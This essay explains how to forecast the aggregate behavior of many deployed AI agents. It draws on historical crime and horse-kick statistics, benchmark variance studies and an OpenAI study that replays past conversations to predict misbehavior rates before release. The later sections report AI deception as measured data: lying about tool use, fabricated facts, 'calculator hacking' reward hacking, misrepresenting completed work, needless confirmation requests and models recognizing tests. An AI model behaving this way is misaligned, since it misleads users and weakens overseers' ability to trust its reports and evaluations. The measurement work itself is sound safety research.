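# Predicting the aggregate behavior of many deployed AI agents

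## What does it mean to predict a population of AI agents?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task in many steps with little supervision. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits the files of a software project, runs commands and uses the results to choose its next step. A company that offers such an agent runs thousands or millions of copies of the same model for different customers. An instance is one running copy, with its own task and record of the work so far. An episode is one task or conversation from start to finish. The population is all the instances in use over a stated period, such as a month, whether or not they are connected.

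Predicting the aggregate behavior of AI agents means forecasting how often a behavior, such as a damaging mistake, will occur across the population, without predicting which episodes it will occur in. For example, nobody can say whether a coding agent will delete the wrong file while working on a particular project, though it probably won't. But if agents run a million such episodes in a month, and about one in 1,000 includes a wrong deletion, then about 1,000 episodes will include one that month, and the next month may well bring about as many. The share of episodes in which a behavior occurs is its rate, here 0.1%. Forecasters hope that this rate stays stable over time.

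### Rate, count and harm

A forecaster can predict the failure rate correctly and still be badly wrong about the number of failures, because that number also depends on how much people use the agents. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, 1 million episodes would produce about 1,000 failures, and twice as many episodes would produce about 2,000. For a product whose use is growing quickly, usage may be harder to forecast than the rate. A 20% error in the expected 1 million episodes would change the expected number of failures by 200.

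Total harm is harder again. Suppose that 999 wrong deletions in every 1,000 cost somebody an hour, and that the remaining one wipes out a company's database and costs 10,000 hours. A month with 1,000 deletions then includes one lost database on average. In about 37% of months, though, there is none, and the total loss is about 1,000 hours. In another 37% there is exactly one, and the loss is about 11,000 hours. In the rest it is 21,000 or more. The rate and the count are the same in all of these months, and the harm differs by a factor of 20. (Some kinds of harm may be so uneven that they have no finite mean or variance at all, which is worse.)

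### Crimes and horse kicks

The idea that a population's behavior can be stable even when its members are unpredictable is at least three centuries old. The Swiss mathematician Jakob Bernoulli gave it a theoretical basis in a book published in 1713, and other eighteenth-century writers found the same pattern in records of births and deaths. The Belgian astronomer and statistician Adolphe Quetelet became its leading promoter in the nineteenth century with *Research on the Propensity for Crime at Different Ages* (1831, English translation 1984). The French government had begun to publish yearly figures from its criminal courts, and Quetelet saw how little they changed from year to year.

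| Year | Accused, crimes against persons | Accused, crimes against property | All accused | Convicted, per 100 accused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1826 | 1,907 | 5,081 | 6,988 | 62 |
| 1827 | 1,911 | 5,018 | 6,929 | 61 |
| 1828 | 1,844 | 5,552 | 7,396 | 61 |
| 1829 | 1,791 | 5,582 | 7,373 | 61 |

Every yearly total is within 3.4% of the average. Before he had the 1830 figures, Quetelet predicted about one accused person for every 4,463 inhabitants and 61 convictions for every 100 accused. He added that he was less sure of 1831 and even less sure of later years. In a much-quoted 1835 passage, reprinted in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime*, he wrote that one could predict how many people would become murderers, forgers and poisoners, almost as one can predict births and deaths.

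Quetelet did not think his tables told him anything about a particular person. In the preface to *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties* (English edition 1842), he compared them to a mortality table, which nobody can use to work out when a given man will die. He also said that the numbers repeat only while their causes stay the same. In 1830, the year of his forecast, the number of accused fell slightly in both France and Belgium, and Quetelet attributed this to the revolutions, which had closed the courts for a time. The explanation is reasonable, but his condition makes the theory hard to refute, because he had announced in advance that he would read any clear miss as a sign that some cause had changed.

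Quetelet himself saw another weakness in the crime statistics. Courts count only the crimes that somebody discovers and prosecutes, and nobody knows how many others take place. He had to assume that the ratio of known to unknown crimes hardly changes, and he admitted that the statistics would be worthless without this assumption. Anyone who counts the failures of AI agents from logs and complaints makes the same assumption.

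The most famous example of such regularity comes from an 1898 booklet by the economist and statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. One section covers soldiers killed by horse kicks in 14 Prussian army corps over the 20 years from 1875 to 1894. Bortkiewicz set aside four corps with an unusual make-up (one had 30 cavalry squadrons instead of the usual 20) and treated the other ten as alike. That left 200 corps-years with 122 deaths, or 0.61 per corps-year.

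He then asked how the deaths would fall if each soldier ran a tiny risk, independently of all the others. The French mathematician Siméon-Denis Poisson had supplied the formula earlier in the century. If the average number of events is m, the chance of seeing exactly k of them is e⁻ᵐmᵏ/k!. With m = 0.61 and 200 corps-years, the comparison comes out like this:

| Deaths in a corps-year | Corps-years observed | Corps-years predicted |
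|---|---|---|
| 0 | 109 | 108.7 |
| 1 | 65 | 66.3 |
| 2 | 22 | 20.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 |

In a Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean, and the variance of the observed counts is also 0.61. The distribution also fits the full set of 14 corps well. It predicts 143.1 corps-years without a death, and there were 144. Although nobody could have predicted which trooper would die next, the average number of deaths was enough to predict how often a corps would have a year with few deaths or many.

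### The law of large numbers

The mathematics behind this is the law of large numbers. If independent draws come from one distribution with a finite mean, the probability that their average differs from that mean by more than any fixed amount goes to zero as the number of draws grows.

We can apply it to the coding agents by scoring an episode 1 if it includes a wrong deletion and 0 if it does not. The mean of this score is the probability of a deletion, p = 0.001, and its variance is p(1 − p) = 0.000999. The variances of independent episodes add, so the number of deletions in a million episodes has a variance of 999 and a standard deviation of about 32. The expected number is 1,000, and in roughly 95% of months the count would lie between 938 and 1,062. This monthly forecast is very good, even though the forecaster can say only that any single episode has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a deletion.

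With 100 times as many episodes, the standard deviation of the count rises to 316, but the expected count rises to 100,000, so the relative error falls from about 3% to 0.3%. More episodes improve precision only by raising the expected number of failures. For a behavior that occurs once in a million episodes, a month with a million episodes is a small sample. The forecaster expects one case and will see none in 37% of months.

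Independence means that news of one failure should not change anyone's expectation about the rest. Instances that share a fault could violate this condition, a little like tosses of a coin that has either two heads or two tails, when nobody knows which. Before the first toss, the probability of heads is one half for every toss. Yet all the tosses will land the same way, so no series of them will come out half heads.

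Draws can come from the same distribution even if some episodes are riskier than others, as long as the mix of episodes stays the same. Suppose that half the episodes are easy, with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, and half are risky, with a rate of 19 in 10,000. The average is still 1 in 1,000 and the standard deviation of the count is still about 32. But if the risky share grows from 50% to 60%, the expected count rises from 1,000 to 1,180, or nearly six standard deviations, even though no agent has become worse at any task.

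A gambler can work out p from the shape of the dice, but a forecaster of crimes, deaths or deleted files can only estimate it from the past record. The calculation above therefore holds for next month only if p stays the same.

### Lexis's test

Quetelet found his figures remarkably steady but did not ask how steady they ought to be. The German economist and statistician Wilhelm Lexis took up that question in a series of works that led up to *Ueber die Theorie der Stabilität statistischer Reihen* (1879). Heiss's encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm* (1968) describes this work as partly a reaction to Quetelet and others, who had simply assumed that the same probability applied throughout.

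Lexis's test compares how much a rate varies across periods or places with how much it would vary by chance. Take the share of boys among each month's births. If every birth were an independent draw with the same probability p of being a boy, and each month had n births, the standard deviation of the monthly shares would be √(p(1 − p)/n). Lexis divided the actual standard deviation by this theoretical one and called the ratio Q (Sheynin, 2008, *Bortkiewicz' Alleged Discovery*). Pure chance would produce a Q near 1. A value above 1 means that the series varies more than chance allows, which statisticians now call overdispersion. A value well below 1 means that the series is suspiciously regular. Lexis said he would conclude that a game was rigged if someone repeatedly drew 100 balls from an urn with equal numbers of black and white and got between 49 and 51 black ones every time.

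Bortkiewicz surveyed the results in 1904, in an essay that Sheynin (2019) translated in *Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz. The theory of population and moral statistics*. The sex ratio at birth varied about as much as a model with one constant probability predicts. Lexis took 24 monthly figures from each of 34 Prussian districts, 816 in all, and with few exceptions they scattered much as draws from an urn would. Yearly birth figures for the counties of England and the départements of France behaved the same way, and so, roughly, did the ratio of boys to girls among children who died before about age five. Almost all other population and "moral" statistics (crime, suicide, marriage) varied more than the model predicts, and for deaths at other ages the spread was often many times the theoretical value. Lexis found no series that was steadier than chance. He concluded that the model fits human societies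 only "in the rarest cases", and that forecasters should not in general use it to predict how widely a figure will range.

Applying the test to Quetelet's own table shows something he had missed, that the yearly totals were far less steady than independence would make them. If the accusations had been independent events with a constant rate, the totals would have had a standard deviation of about 85. The actual figure was 247, so Q is about 2.9. A forecaster who knew the true average and drew the usual 95% range around it would have been wrong in all four years. The excess comes from crimes against property, which jumped by more than 10% between 1827 and 1828 and have a Q of about 4.1. Q is 1.3 for crimes against persons and 1.1 for the conviction rate. Four years is a very small sample. According to Heiss, Q² averages 1 under pure chance, with a variance of about 2/(n − 1) for n periods,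 which here means a standard deviation of roughly 0.8. Crimes against persons and the conviction rate are within that margin, but property crime is far outside it. Quetelet was still right that the totals were steady enough to be useful.

Lexis explained the excess by splitting the variance into ordinary chance, which shrinks as the number of observations grows, and movement in the underlying probability, which a larger sample does not reduce. Suppose that the true rate of wrong deletions drifts from month to month with a standard deviation of 10%, so it is typically between 0.9 and 1.1 per 1,000. With 1,000 episodes a month, Q is 1.005 and the drift is invisible. With a million episodes, Q is 3.3 and the standard deviation of the count is 105 instead of 32. Lexis found this effect even in the sex ratio at birth, the series that came closest to pure chance. The ratio seemed to vary only by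 chance in the separate registration districts of England, but for the whole country, with about 730,000 births a year, Q was about 1.6, even though the ratio stayed between 1.035 and 1.047 boys per girl.

For this reason, the close fit of the horse-kick data is compatible with a constant risk but is only weak evidence for one. If the real risk had differed by 20% from one corps-year to another, the variance would have risen from 0.61 to about 0.62, a change far too small to detect in 200 corps-years. Bortkiewicz knew that small counts bring Q close to 1 and based his "law of small numbers" on this, though Sheynin considers it only a principle because it was never stated mathematically.

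A high Q can also have more than one cause. Lexis took it as a sign that the probability had changed between periods, but events that trigger one another can produce the same excess spread even when the underlying rate is constant. Sheynin reports that later work, above all by the Russian statistician Aleksandr Chuprov, left hardly anything of Lexis's theory about what different values of Q mean. The comparison of actual with expected spread survived, and Heiss describes its close ties to the chi-square test and the analysis of variance, both standard tools today.

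Lexis attributed the steadiness of societies to how slowly their make-up changes. Barring catastrophe, people are born, grow old and change occupation too gradually to alter a nation much in a year. It isn't obvious that anything similar slows change in a population of AI agents. The instances run the same model, the developer can replace that model in all of them within a day, and customers can bring new kinds of work within weeks. We therefore don't know how large Q is for agents. Next month's wrong deletions might fall within 60 or so of 1,000, or only within several hundred, and we don't yet know how either range compares with what anyone can predict about a single run.

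## How predictable is a single agent's run?

A run here is one attempt at a test task, the laboratory version of an episode. The same agent may succeed on one run of a task and fail on the next, so one run is not enough to predict all the others.

A language model produces text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. It computes a probability for every candidate and picks one at random according to those probabilities, so two copies with identical instructions can soon produce different text. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called the temperature, and at temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely word. Some variation remains even then, because computers round their arithmetic. The same sum done in a different order can give a slightly different answer, and the order may depend on how busy the server is. When two words are almost equally likely,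 this small difference is enough to change which one the model picks.

A switched word matters most when it changes what the agent does, because every action and its result go into the record the model uses to choose its next step. A coding agent that starts with the wrong file may still be working on it twenty steps later. Tools also vary between runs, since a search engine may return different pages on different days and a website that worked before may time out.

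An agent's score can vary widely between attempts at the same task. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another. Another model, Doubao, scored 0.10 on all three attempts. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that 42% of agent configurations finished in some runs but not in others, and that this figure ranged from 18% to 72% depending on the task.

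### Measuring reliability

A success rate doesn't show this variation. An agent that completes 60% of its tasks may succeed every time on the same 60%, or it may have a 60% chance on each. If the same tasks always fail, users can do those tasks themselves, but they can't plan that way if any task might fail.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues proposed twelve measures to separate such cases. They cover consistency between runs, robustness to faults and reworded instructions, predictability, and safety. The overall reliability score averages the first three categories and leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare disaster.

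They measure consistency in three ways:

- **Outcome.** If p is the share of runs in which an agent solves a task, its score on that task is (2p − 1)². With five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Constant failure counts as perfect consistency, since the aim is to separate reliability from ability. (A fair coin would average 0.2 over five tosses, so a score slightly above zero means very little.)
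- **Actions.** One measure compares how often each type of action occurs in different runs. Another compares the order, by counting the changes needed to turn one sequence of actions into the other.
- **Cost.** For time, money and other resources, they divide the standard deviation across runs by the mean, average the results and convert them to a score between 0 and 1. A typical spread of half the mean gives 0.61.

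To measure predictability, the researchers asked each agent after it finished how confident it was that it had succeeded. Calibration is how closely confidence matches the success rate, so a well-calibrated agent succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is how consistently an agent gives higher confidence to successes than to failures. The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, reflects both.

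Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The 165 questions from GAIA require web searches, files and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the researchers kept only the 26 tasks that an earlier check had found free of errors. Each agent attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the model allowed it.

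Accuracy rose steadily over those two years, but reliability rose much less. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. Agents tended to choose similar types of actions from run to run but perform them in a different order.

The results on confidence are the most relevant to forecasting. Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. So on GAIA, the models' confidence became a better predictor of their overall success rate but not of individual results.

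I would not rely too heavily on the overall score. Most models were already close to the maximum on two of the three robustness measures, so the average had little room to rise, and there were only 26 tasks. On the other hand, running the agents at temperature zero may have made them look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

### How much is chance?

*Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) used repeated runs to isolate the role of chance. The data come from Toolathlon, a benchmark of 108 tasks in applications such as email, spreadsheets and online shops. Each of 22 models attempted each task three times, and all three results were available for 2,286 model-task pairs.

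| Result of three runs | Model-task pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Three successes | 286 | 12.5% |
| Mixed | 515 | 22.5% |
| Three failures | 1,485 | 65.0% |

The model, task and instructions were the same within each of the 515 mixed pairs, so the different outcomes must come from some form of chance. Lee attributes them to the random choice of words alone, though rounding and varying tool responses could also contribute.

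Chance looks more important once we set aside the tasks that a model never solved. Of the 801 pairs with at least one success, 64% also had a failure. For the best model, Claude 4.5 Opus, the figure was 47%. Three runs are also too few to show all of the uncertainty. A model with a 90% chance of success will succeed three times in a row 73% of the time, and so look perfectly reliable.

The same counts give a rough idea of how predictable a single run is. About 24% of the runs succeeded, so a forecaster who always predicted failure would have been wrong 24% of the time. A forecaster who predicted each run from the same model's other two attempts at the task, and tossed a coin when those disagreed, would still have been wrong 15% of the time.

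To examine how the failed runs went wrong, Lee listed the tools that appeared in more than half of each task's successful runs, then measured how closely each run kept to that list. Within mixed pairs, successful runs kept closer to it on average, but the difference was modest and appeared in only 60% of pairs. Lee detected no difference in the first half of a run. After an unusual tool call, the chance that the next call would also be unusual rose by 22.7 percentage points from a baseline of 18.1%.

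This is consistent with small accidents accumulating, rather than a single early mistake causing the run to fail. Lee interprets the drift as a cause of failure, but an agent that is already failing might also turn to unusual tools. Lee acknowledges that some unobserved factor could cause both the drift and the failure, and that ruling this out would require an experiment.

### Predicting success from the task

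Researchers usually score forecasts of success by their AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the forecast rated a randomly chosen successful run higher than a randomly chosen failed run, with ties counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, adapted a method from exam design in which the chance of success depends on the agent's ability minus the task's difficulty. They estimated the difficulty of new tasks from the problem statement, existing code, tests and a reference solution. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from software projects, their forecasts had an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.786 using the problem statement alone and 0.718 using only each agent's average success rate. On two benchmarks not used to fit the model, the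 best AUROCs were about 0.70 and 0.74.

Even these figures make the forecasts look better than they are, because a forecaster can score well just by telling strong agents from weak ones. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, assigned the same difficulty to every task in their data and still got an AUROC of 0.715. They then tested the ranking of difficulty directly, on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks. The rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty, where 1 is a perfect ranking, was 0.40, or 0.23 on unfamiliar benchmarks.

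Even knowing a task's difficulty exactly would not show which runs of that task will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two tasks from the Django software project. The same agent attempted each task ten times, solving one nine times and the other once. A forecast that gives every run the success rate of its task scores an AUROC of 0.90 across the 20 runs. But it gives all ten runs of the easier task the same forecast, so it cannot identify the one that failed. On a larger set of 80,036 runs, a similar forecast scored 0.945 overall and exactly 0.5 among runs of the same task.

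Watching the run helps little with prediction at first. Among runs of the same task, the early monitors that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested scored 0.50 to 0.55. Prediction improved later in the run, reaching 0.65 after 20 turns in the data from older Llama models. Weak agents were also easier to predict. Across 17 models in another data set, the score was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. These tests can't rule out a faint early signal, but most of what anyone can currently predict about a run before it is well under way comes from knowing the task.

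### Asking the agent

The agent's own estimate is usually a worse guide. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for estimates on 100 difficult coding tasks, before the work began and after another copy of the same model had written a solution.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average forecast after the run | AUROC before the run |
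|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 |

With so few tasks, even the two better AUROCs are hard to tell from guessing. A more recent test, *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), used 87 open conjectures in mathematics. The model's predicted chance of success averaged 62%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its ranking of the conjectures was still useful, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved two of the 42 conjectures with predictions in the fifties and three of the eight with predictions in the eighties.

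Hard tasks may exaggerate overconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of 11 models, found overconfidence on average but underconfidence on the easiest tasks. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that newer and larger models were typically no more accurate at predicting beforehand whether they would succeed at coding tasks, although Claude models were improving. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), training raised the AUROC of first-step forecasts from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700. The trained agents got better at predicting which tasks they were likely to fail, but their first-step forecasts were still no better than chance at predicting which runs of the same task would fail.

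### What a 90% forecast leaves open

Forecasters can correct for overconfidence. If tasks given a 75% chance of success have succeeded only 30% of the time, a forecaster can lower the next 75% forecast to 30%. But even if the correction works perfectly, one in ten tasks with a corrected forecast of 90% will still fail, and we can't tell from the forecast which ones.

Whether anyone could do better depends on whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time. If it always fails on the same tenth of the tasks, a better forecaster might learn to recognize them. If every task has a 10% chance of failure, the best possible forecast before a run starts is a 90% chance of success. Distinguishing these cases requires attempting each task more than once. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between confidence in one response and confidence in the success rate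 over many.

If we take 90% and 10% as the true success rates on the easier and harder Django tasks, then in 10,000 runs split evenly between tasks like these, we expect 4,500 successes on the easy tasks and 500 on the hard ones, or 5,000 in all. Each run has a variance of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the number of successes has a variance of 900 and a standard deviation of 30. If the runs are independent and the mix of tasks is as expected (neither is guaranteed in real use), the overall success rate will be between 49.4% and 50.6% about 95% of the time.

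Somebody who knows which tasks are easy and bets on the likelier outcome of each run will still be wrong about 1,000 times in 10,000. More runs would make the overall rate even easier to predict, but about 10% of the individual bets would still be wrong.

On real benchmarks, too, an agent's overall score varies less between runs than its score on a single task can. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that an agent's score on a whole benchmark varies by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Qwen's score on the single expense-reimbursement task varied by 70 percentage points.

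## How accurately can misbehavior rates be forecast before release?

Even a stable benchmark score may not carry over to real use, because people bring different tasks to a released model than benchmark designers do. Developers also test for misbehavior with prompts they wrote or selected to be difficult, and the failure rate on those can differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use. OpenAI has tried a more direct method, deployment simulation, which replays real past conversations using an unreleased model and counts how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares the method's forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release.

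### Replaying old conversations

The method has five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has seen before.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions for each kind, and record how often each one occurs. These rates are the forecast.
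5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare.

Each replay generates only one reply, because the user's later messages were responses to the old model. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

The grader is a language model, GPT-5 Thinking. For deception and similar behaviors, it also reads the tested model's reasoning before the answer. Since the forecast and the measured outcome both depend on the same grader, its mistakes can cancel out when the two are compared. If it misses half of all lies in both, the forecast may look perfect while the true rate is twice as high. Quetelet had the same problem with undiscovered crimes.

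The data are about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the Thinking versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. About 700,000 of them are with GPT-5.4. OpenAI used only conversations from people who let it use their data to improve models. It left out business accounts, conversations with attachments and its coding agent, Codex, so the main results concern chat much more than agents.

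For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 behaviors. Eleven are kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and most of the other nine are forms of deception, such as inventing the results of a tool. The researchers registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. After the release, they made the replay more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the actual rates. The main results use the April forecasts. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are reconstructions made when the outcomes already existed.

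### Direction and size

The easiest thing to forecast is whether a behavior will become more or less common. The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's standard set of difficult prompts, real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They tested both methods on nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model, for 27 comparisons in all. In 13 of these, the actual rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of those 13 cases, and the difficult prompts did so in seven.

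This comparison slightly understates how well the difficult prompts predict, because three of their six misses were ties on extremism, where none of the models had failed any prompt. Without those three cases, the simulation was right nine times out of ten and the difficult prompts seven. For the 14 smaller changes, the simulation was right eight times and the difficult prompts nine times, both close to chance.

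OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median forecast error of 1.5, calculated by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller. If the actual rate is 10 in 100,000 replies, a forecast with the median error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000. Over 60 forecasts for three releases, the correlation between forecast and actual rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

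That correlation is less impressive than it looks because some behaviors are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that ranks them roughly correctly will score well. For the 20 GPT-5.4 forecasts alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88. Using GPT-5.2's rates unchanged as the forecast for GPT-5.4 gives about 0.87.

### The old rate as a forecast

A persistence baseline is a forecast that nothing will change. Williams and colleagues had registered the hypothesis that their simulation would beat this baseline, but it didn't. The table shows four behaviors for which the simulation came closer, followed by four for which the old rate did.

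| Behavior (per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 rate | GPT-5.4 forecast | GPT-5.4 actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
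| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation was closer for 11 of the 20 behaviors but did slightly worse on the registered test. That test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the actual count, then averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over all 20 behaviors. The one-sided p-value was 0.66, meaning that if the methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favorable to the simulation about two times in three.

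This scoring method gives common behaviors the most weight. Compared with the old rate, the simulation did worst on fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise. Its advantage on lying about tools was almost as large. The April registration had listed GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the old rate look like a much worse forecast than it was. Before the correction, the average favored the simulation, but only weakly (p = 0.20).

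The simulation did better than the difficult prompts on six of nine kinds of content (p = 0.047). The researchers don't count this as a confirmed prediction, because they had to correct an error in the baseline after seeing the outcomes. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reported the simulation's success on direction but left out the persistence result.

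Williams and colleagues defend their method by pointing out that it did best where rates changed most. It beat the old rate for eight of the 11 behaviors that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Developers most want to know about large changes, but nobody can tell before release which behaviors will change that much. Selecting those behaviors afterwards also guarantees that the old rate will be wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 for each of them.

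Before release, a developer has to decide from the forecasts alone. For eight of the 20 behaviors, the simulation forecast a rate that differed from GPT-5.2's actual rate by a factor of at least 1.5. The rate then moved in the forecast direction for five of those behaviors and in the opposite direction for the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking).

Some of these misses come from a steady bias in the replay. The simulation estimated the harassment rate at 36.5 for GPT-5.4 and 37.6 for GPT-5.2, whose real rate was 56. The two estimates are close, which correctly suggests that the real rate would change little. The two methods can therefore be combined by multiplying the old real rate by the ratio of the new simulated rate to the old one. For the nine kinds of disallowed content with published figures, this combination has a median error of about 1.25, compared with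 1.5 for the simulation and 1.4 for the old rate. Nine cases examined after the fact can't establish that the combination is more accurate, but a developer would already have all the data it requires before release.

### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, ChatGPT uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI considers this a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn credit in training without doing what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1.

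The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases in 100,000 replies, about a sixth of the rate under GPT-5.2. The actual rate was 35.2, three times the GPT-5.2 rate. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

To find the source of their errors, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference in rates had to come from the replay environment (or from chance). They also compared this replay with the original forecast, which had used conversations from GPT-5.2. The model and the environment were the same in both, so that difference measures how much the conversations had changed. The two errors multiply:

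forecast ÷ actual rate = (replay of old conversations ÷ replay of new ones) × (replay of new ones ÷ actual rate)

The first factor is the effect of changed conversations, and the second is the effect of the environment. The two effects can partly cancel each other out.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect environment, the worst error for any behavior would have been about 2.5-fold. By that estimate, the environment alone accounts for a factor of at least eight in the error for calculator hacking. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating the replies with different software from that used to serve real users, and they say they have since fixed this.

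That is fairly encouraging, since a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what users will ask. But GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are similar models released a few months apart, so the result doesn't show that old conversations would work as well for a model with new abilities, which people might use differently.

Calculator hacking is also the best evidence that replay can reveal a new kind of misbehavior. The automated search would have found it in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. A persistence baseline could not have predicted it, because there was no earlier rate to carry forward. But this is only one example, identified in retrospect, and the behavior was fairly common.

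For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted that no new misaligned behavior would occur in more than about 1 in 35,000 replies. In a sample of 700,000 replies, a behavior at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The search of real conversations found no new misaligned behavior, consistent with the prediction. The calculation assumes that the search never misses a behavior that appears at least ten times.

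### How regular are the rates?

The persistence baseline did well partly because many rates hardly changed. In 13 of the 20 categories, GPT-5.4's rate was within a factor of two of GPT-5.2's. Two of the most common behaviors, concealing uncertainty and misrepresenting completed work, changed by little more than 1%. Across all four releases, some rates look much steadier than others.

| Rate per 100,000 replies | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
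|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Violence | 7.7 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 13.7 |
| Sexual content | 69.4 | 53.0 | 88.7 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 32.0 | 70.4 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

Across the nine kinds of content with figures for every release, the median change was 1.8-fold from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, then 1.3-fold and 1.4-fold for the next two releases. The previous release's rate is therefore a reasonable first guess for the next one. But these rates are much less steady than Quetelet's crime figures, whose largest year-to-year jump was about 10%.

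Lexis's comparison with chance also shows that the underlying rates of behaviors such as fabricating facts and lying about tools change between models. With about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 and 700,000 from GPT-5.4, the 20% rise in fabricated facts is about four times the standard error of the difference. Lying about tools more than tripled, which is far more than chance could explain.

A model's misbehavior rate can also change while its name stays the same. Williams and colleagues compared how much weekly rates varied within each release with how much they changed between neighboring releases, leaving out GPT-5.4 because its data covered too short a period. For the median behavior, rates varied more within a release than between releases, but the reverse was true for the quarter of behaviors that varied most.

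One explanation is that a new release changes a few behaviors a lot and most very little, while other conditions change from week to week, as users bring different requests and OpenAI updates the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation). Chance probably also contributes. GPT-5.1 has about 50,000 sampled conversations a week, so a behavior with a rate of 10 in 100,000 would appear about five times a week, with a standard deviation of more than two.

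The researchers sampled old conversations from a long period, hoping to smooth out seasonal effects, but they now think the most recent conversations might have worked better. Likewise, for the persistence baseline, last week's rate may be a better guide than an average over several months.

### Can the model tell?

A forecast from replay would underestimate misbehavior if the model recognized the replay and behaved better than usual. OpenAI reports that awareness of being tested has influenced the results of some alignment tests. Williams and colleagues looked for signs of this awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation came from a test, searched the model's reasoning for explicit statements about being tested, and searched it for thoughts about how somebody might grade or oversee it.

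| Sign of awareness | Real use | Replay | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy calls it a test | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Reasoning about grading or oversight | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

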